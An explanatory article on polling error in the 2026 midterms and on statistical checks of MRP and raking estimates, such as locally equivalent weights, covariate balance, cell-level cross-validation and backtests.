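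Polling averages also underestimated the Democrats. Stevenson (2026), in *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections*, compared RealClearPolling's final averages with the vote count as of the day after the election. The averages showed the wrong candidate leading in the Texas race for governor and the South Carolina Senate race, and the largest errors exceeded nine points.

Judging a national poll by its distance from the average can be misleading. The last poll in Morris's own series had the Democrats ahead by 12 points in the House vote, compared with about 9 in the average of late polls and about 14 in the count. Before the election, his poll looked 3 points too Democratic, but it was actually about 2 points too Republican, and the average was about 5 points too Republican. Different kinds of polls also agreed with each other but underestimated the Democratic lead. Earlier in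 the campaign, FiftyPlusOne had found that polls of individual House and Senate races implied a national Democratic lead of 7 to 8 points, fairly close to the late national polls.

Choosing pollsters by their record would have helped only sometimes. Stevenson (2026), in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, calculated each pollster's average absolute error in the Senate toss-ups it had covered:

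| Pollster | Average error in the lead | Races |
|---|---:|---:|
| New York Times/Siena | 2.1 points | 6 |
| AtlasIntel | 2.4 points | 6 |
| YouGov | 4.0 points | 5 |
| InsiderAdvantage | 4.9 points | 4 |
| Emerson | 7.2 points | 4 |

Every error above 5 points understated the Democrats. AtlasIntel had also done well in 2024. New York Times/Siena ranked first in 2026 and Emerson last, although Emerson had been more accurate than PoSSUM in 2024 and New York Times/Siena had not. The ranking is approximate because the pollsters didn't all cover the same races. Still, an average that gave Emerson extra weight for its 2024 performance would have been further from the 2026 results.

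## How can a forecaster test for these biases before the election?

In September 2016, Nate Cohn of *The New York Times* gave four outside teams the raw data from a Florida poll and asked each to estimate Hillary Clinton's lead over Donald Trump. They all had the same 867 interviews, from a poll the newspaper ran with Siena College. Gelman (2016), in *Trump +1 in Florida*, lists the results:

| Team | Estimate |
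|---|---:|
| Omero, Green and Rosenblatt | Clinton +4 |
| Franklin | Clinton +3 |
| Ruffini | Clinton +1 |
| *The New York Times* and Siena College | Clinton +1 |
| Corbett-Davies, Gelman and Rothschild | Trump +1 |

Each team chose its own way to weight the sample and identify likely voters, according to Daily Kos' *A fascinating look inside the making of a poll*. HuffPost attributed the spread in results to the teams' definitions of likely voters. Gelman, whose team was the only one to use MRP, gives a different reason for its result. The sample had more registered Democrats than his team expected among voters, so the team adjusted for party registration. It could do this because the respondents came from a list of registered voters and the 2012 election records supplied a target. Raking could have used the same variable, so the gap isn't evidence that MRP itself favoured Trump.

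The five leads have a standard deviation of about 2 points, or 1 point on each candidate's share. With 867 interviews, sampling error has a standard deviation of at least 1.7 points on a share. If the two are independent, their combined standard deviation is about 2.0 points on a share.

That total still leaves out any error the teams had in common. They could make different assumptions about the electorate and choose different models, but they all used the same people's answers to the same questions. Shirani-Mehr (2018) lists four kinds of error that the usual margin of error omits: frame, nonresponse, measurement and specification.

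Although Trump's 1.2-point win in Florida seems to favour the MRP estimate, an estimate of Clinton +1 could have been right in September. AAPOR's *2016 Election Polling Report* (2023) found that about 13% of voters there decided in the final week and favoured Trump by 17 points. These voters added about 2.2 points to his margin.

Reanalysing the same interviews can reveal a much larger problem in a primary, where few people vote. Morris reweighted one pollster's interviews from Wisconsin's August 2026 primary to match the people who, according to voter files, usually vote in such primaries. The error in the lead fell from about 24 points in the raw data to about 10.

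### How much each respondent counts

Comparing the final estimates doesn't show how each method used the respondents. With raking this is easy to see, because the estimate is a weighted average of the answers:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i\, y_i$$

MRP with a logistic regression has no such weights. Giordano, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification*, define a substitute. They calculate how fast the estimate would move if one person's answer changed slightly:

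$$w_i = n\,\frac{\partial\hat\theta}{\partial y_i}$$

For a set of answers ỹ close to the real answers *y*, the estimate is then approximately

$$\hat\theta(\tilde y) \approx \hat\theta(y) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i(\tilde y_i - y_i)$$

When the observed answers change slightly, the MRP estimate therefore changes by a weighted average of those changes. Applying the same weights to the answers may not give the estimate itself.

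A forecaster can compute the weights from the existing posterior draws, without refitting the model. In a logistic regression, a respondent's weight is *n* times the covariance, across the draws, between that person's score and the final estimate. Suppose a survey has 1,000 respondents, the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.016 across the draws, and one respondent's score has a standard deviation of 0.2. If their correlation is 0.3, the weight is 1,000 × 0.3 × 0.016 × 0.2 = 0.96, so this person counts about as much as in an unweighted average. If the correlation is −0.1, the weight is −0.32.

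A negative weight means the estimate would fall if the respondent became *more* favourable to the Democrat. In the earlier sample with no older women, a model without interactions predicts older women's support for the Democrat by adding the difference between younger women and younger men to older men's support. More Democratic support among younger men reduces that difference, which lowers the prediction for older women. If older women are a large part of the electorate, younger men can have negative weights in the overall estimate.

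### Covariate balance

Pollsters routinely check *covariate balance*, or how closely the weighted sample resembles the population. Locally equivalent weights allow the same check on MRP. Suppose older graduates are 10% of the population but only 6% of the sample after weighting. If their support for the Democrat rose by 5 points, the true result would rise by 0.5 points and the MRP estimate by only 0.3.

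Giordano and colleagues tried this on a textbook analysis of the 2020 presidential election. They used 4,803 interviews from Nationscape, a series of large online surveys with non-random samples. Of the respondents who chose one of the two main candidates, 53.9% supported Joe Biden. The MRP model included gender, four age groups, education and state, with a frame from the 2019 American Community Survey. For comparison, they raked the sample to nearly the same variables, using four regions instead of states.

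Raking and MRP both put Biden on 52.2%, with broadly similar weights and estimated sampling error. Raking matched the population exactly on each separate characteristic, by design, and MRP came very close. Both also matched the population well on pairs of characteristics, such as age combined with education, that neither had explicitly adjusted for.

Biden won 52.3% of the two-party vote, so both estimates were almost exactly right, but a forecaster could not have known this in advance from the balance check. The check showed only that the choice between MRP and raking hardly mattered for the national figure. If the sample had contained too many Democrats within each demographic group, both methods would have been wrong by about the same amount.

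A forecaster could look for that problem by extending the check to a variable outside the model. Giordano and colleagues checked only the variables they had used for raking, individually and in pairs. Suppose a similar survey also asked about the 2016 vote, and the weighted respondents split 54 to 46 for Clinton instead of the true 51 to 49. If support for Biden is 85 points higher among Clinton voters than among Trump voters, the imbalance would inflate Biden's estimated share by about 0.03 × 85 = 2.6 points. This check requires only the total for past vote, whereas adding past vote to the model would require its distribution across all the cells. Faulty memories and changes in turnout can still distort the comparison. The forecaster should also repeat the check for each close state, because state imbalances can cancel out in the national total.

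In another example, a survey asked 4,364 married women, recruited through Twitter, whether they had kept their surnames. In the raw data, 46% had, while MRP estimated 29% and raking 26%. MRP balanced the separate characteristics well, but not the combination of postgraduate education and a recent marriage. Raking balanced that combination even though it too had adjusted only for the separate totals. Under MRP, women in this group had a negative total weight, so if more of them had kept their names, the national estimate would have fallen.

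Adding the interaction to the model largely fixed the balance but barely changed the estimate, because the original model had already predicted the group's answers accurately on average. Poor balance therefore shows that an estimate could be wrong if a group behaved differently, and the analyst still has to find out whether it did. Even a correctly specified logistic model can fail the balance check, because the model works on the log-odds scale and the check measures changes in percentage points.

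The third example estimated support for same-sex marriage in California from 6,341 interviews in national polls. MRP gave 45.7% and raking 34.5%, largely because only MRP used geography. Several age and education groups were less well balanced under MRP than in the unweighted sample. But when Giordano and colleagues changed some of the answers and refitted the model, the estimate didn't change as expected from the weights. The approximation worked well in the surname example but not in this one, so a forecaster who finds a serious imbalance should refit the model with altered answers before relying on the weights.

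### Why cross-validation can choose the wrong model

In ordinary cross-validation, an analyst hides some respondents' answers, fits the model to the rest and scores its predictions of the hidden answers. Those answers also come from people who chose to respond, so if Democrats in every cell are more willing than others to respond, a model that overestimates Democratic support will still score well.

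Weighting the cross-validation scores to match the population corrects for the sample's demographic mix, but the model with the better score can still have the worse state estimate. Suppose a state has two equally large cells, each with 50% support for the Democrat. Model A predicts 52% in both, while Model B predicts 44% in one and 56% in the other. Model A gets the better score because it is closer in each cell, but its state estimate is 2 points too high. Model B's state estimate is exactly right because its errors cancel.

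Kuh, Kennedy and colleagues (2022) used simulations to test cross-validation as a way to compare MRP models. They found that this averaging of errors mattered more than unrepresentative samples, which they had expected to be the main difficulty. They drew 1,000 people from each of 100 artificial populations and fitted 15 models. Two variables strongly predicted the outcome, but only one of them strongly predicted who entered the sample.

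Models with that variable and not the other gave population estimates almost as good as the full model's. Cross-validation scored models with only the other variable slightly better, even though they left the bias in place. Weighting the scores improved the ranking somewhat. Both the weighted and unweighted scores ranked models with both variables first, so a forecaster who can add only one of them to the frame is most at risk of choosing the wrong one.

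Kennedy, Vehtari and Gelman (2023), in *Model validation for aggregate inferences in out-of-sample prediction*, propose hiding one whole cell at a time. If *p*<sub>−c</sub> is the prediction for cell *c* from a model fitted without it, and ȳ<sub>c</sub> is the average of the hidden answers, the estimated error is

$$\frac{\sum_c N_c\,(p_{-c} - \bar y_c)}{\sum_c N_c}$$

This score keeps the sign of each error, so positive and negative errors can cancel, as they do in the MRP estimate. In simulations, it ranked the models correctly but considerably understated the size of their errors. It is therefore useful for choosing a model but unsuitable for a published margin of error.

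It also needs a respondent in every cell, which election surveys rarely have. For empty cells, Kennedy and colleagues substitute predictions from a trusted reference model. When that model lacked the variable needed to remove the bias, the rankings no longer agreed with those from the observed cells.

Kuh and colleagues also found that the best model can differ from one area to another, so a forecaster interested in close states should score the predictions for those states. Hiding whole areas from the model tests how well it predicts places with no respondents. *Correcting socioeconomic bias in mobile phone mobility estimates* (2026) used this design for an MRP model of travel. The model's 94% intervals for individual cells contained the observed value only 43% of the time, but coverage was better for larger groups. A model that scores poorly on cells may therefore still estimate areas well.

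### Crossing frames, samples and past vote

A forecaster can test several choices together by fitting the model to different samples and averaging the predictions over different frames:

1. Choose two or three plausible frames, such as adult citizens and likely voters. Marbach's bounds can supply more extreme ones where the census lacks a joint table.
2. Choose two or three sets of respondents, such as everyone and only those the pollster recruited at random.
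3. Fit the model to each set, once with past vote and once without.
4. Average the predictions from every fit over every frame.
5. For each combination, record the average change in the area estimates from a baseline. Also regress the estimates on the areas' last results and record the change in slope.

Two frames and two samples require four fits and give eight sets of estimates. Three of each require six fits and give 18.

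Adding past vote to the frame should leave the demographic totals unchanged. Otherwise, the measured effect of adding past vote will include the effect of changing those totals. *PoSSUM* prevented this by raking the extended frame back to the original totals.

The next table has invented results for a survey that combines volunteers with randomly recruited people. A negative shift is a lower Democratic share.

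| Past vote in model | Respondents | Frame | Mean shift | Change in slope |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| No | Everyone | Citizens | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| No | Everyone | Likely voters | −1.0 | 0.00 |
| No | Random recruits | Citizens | −2.0 | −0.05 |
| No | Random recruits | Likely voters | −3.0 | −0.05 |
| Yes | Everyone | Citizens | −2.5 | +0.10 |
| Yes | Everyone | Likely voters | −3.5 | +0.10 |
| Yes | Random recruits | Citizens | −2.7 | +0.08 |
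| Yes | Random recruits | Likely voters | −3.7 | +0.08 |

The forecaster can find the frame effect by comparing rows that differ only in the frame, and the sample effect by comparing rows that differ only in the respondents. Switching from citizens to likely voters lowers the estimate by 1 point in all four pairs. Dropping the volunteers lowers it by 2 points when the model omits past vote, but by only 0.2 points when the model includes it. Most of the difference between volunteers and random recruits is therefore a difference in past vote, which the larger model can correct. To choose between the frames, the forecaster needs better evidence on turnout.

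The two effects need not add up so neatly. If the cell shares change by Δπ<sub>c</sub> and the predictions by Δ*p*<sub>c</sub>, the total change in an area's estimate is

$$\sum_c \Delta\pi_c\, p_c + \sum_c \pi_c\,\Delta p_c + \sum_c \Delta\pi_c\,\Delta p_c$$

The first term is the frame effect and the second is the sample effect. The third term is large when the new sample changes predictions most for groups whose shares differ between the old and new frames. The frame effect then depends on which sample is used.

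Dropping respondents also makes the sample smaller, which increases pooling. The forecaster should repeat the test on random subsets of the full sample, each as large as the restricted one. If the slope in these subsets also falls by 0.05 but the mean does not move, the flatter slope comes from the smaller sample and the 2-point shift comes from losing the volunteers.

A higher slope after adding past vote isn't necessarily an improvement, because false recall can raise it too.

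Cerina and Duch applied the same MRP approach to several unrepresentative samples from 2020, and the bias in the Democratic share ranged from zero to 4 points depending on the sample. The share of results that fell inside the intervals ranged from 22% for the largest sample, with more than 30,000 people, to 84% for the smallest, with fewer than 3,000. The larger sample had narrower intervals, so bias more easily pushed results outside them.

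### A backtest with the old information

The forecaster can run the same combinations of sample and census frame on an earlier election and compare the estimates with the result. The test imitates a forecast only if it uses no information from after that election.

Metrick and Wang followed this rule for past results, but not for their survey data or their 2024 census table. A stricter test would use only the interviews, voter files, census tables and district lines available by a cut-off date, perhaps a week before the past election.

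The analyst also has to choose the model before seeing how each version performs. Suppose eight versions are equally good and have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. On average, the version that does best in one backtest will miss by about 0.2 points in that backtest and by about 1.2 points at the next election. Real versions share most of their data, so the gap would be smaller, but the best version's backtest error would still understate the error to expect at the next election. Testing on more than one election and publishing the results for every version both help.

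Counting the results that fall outside the intervals is a weak test of partisan bias. Seven of the eight misses in Metrick and Wang's corrected estimates for 2024 were in the same direction, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 7% of the time. The average error across all districts was much stronger evidence of bias.

Metrick and Wang also used a visual test called a lineup, placing a plot of the real election in a random position among plots of eight elections simulated from the model. If people who haven't seen the result can pick out the real plot, the simulations differ visibly from it. After the correction, the real election was much harder to pick out. A forecaster can use the same test in a backtest to look for curved patterns or unusual groups of districts that an average error would not show.

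### Two electorates with the same poll

These tests cannot detect a difference between respondents and nonrespondents if no available variable records it. Suppose 52% of respondents in every cell of a state support the Democrat. That could be the true share, or the state could be tied, with Democrats about 8% more likely to answer the poll than Republicans in the same cell.

The forecaster would have the same data in both cases, so every weight, balance check, cross-validation score and row of the sensitivity table would be identical. A backtest could reveal such a difference at an earlier election, but a forecaster who applies the result to the next election assumes that the difference has lasted.

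Comparing a forecast with other polls may not reveal its bias, because those polls may share it. Chooi cites an average of 25 polls that had Kamala Harris ahead by 1.6 points in 2024, but Trump won the national vote by about 1.5 points. A forecast that matched that average would have missed the margin by about 3 points.

A forecaster can calculate how large a hidden difference in response rates between the two candidates' supporters would have to be to change the winner. If a model with only demographics estimates 52% for one candidate, any difference above 8% would be enough. AAPOR's review of the 2024 polls implies a difference of about 11% after demographic weighting, if nonresponse caused all of the remaining error, so the 52% estimate would not be a safe lead.
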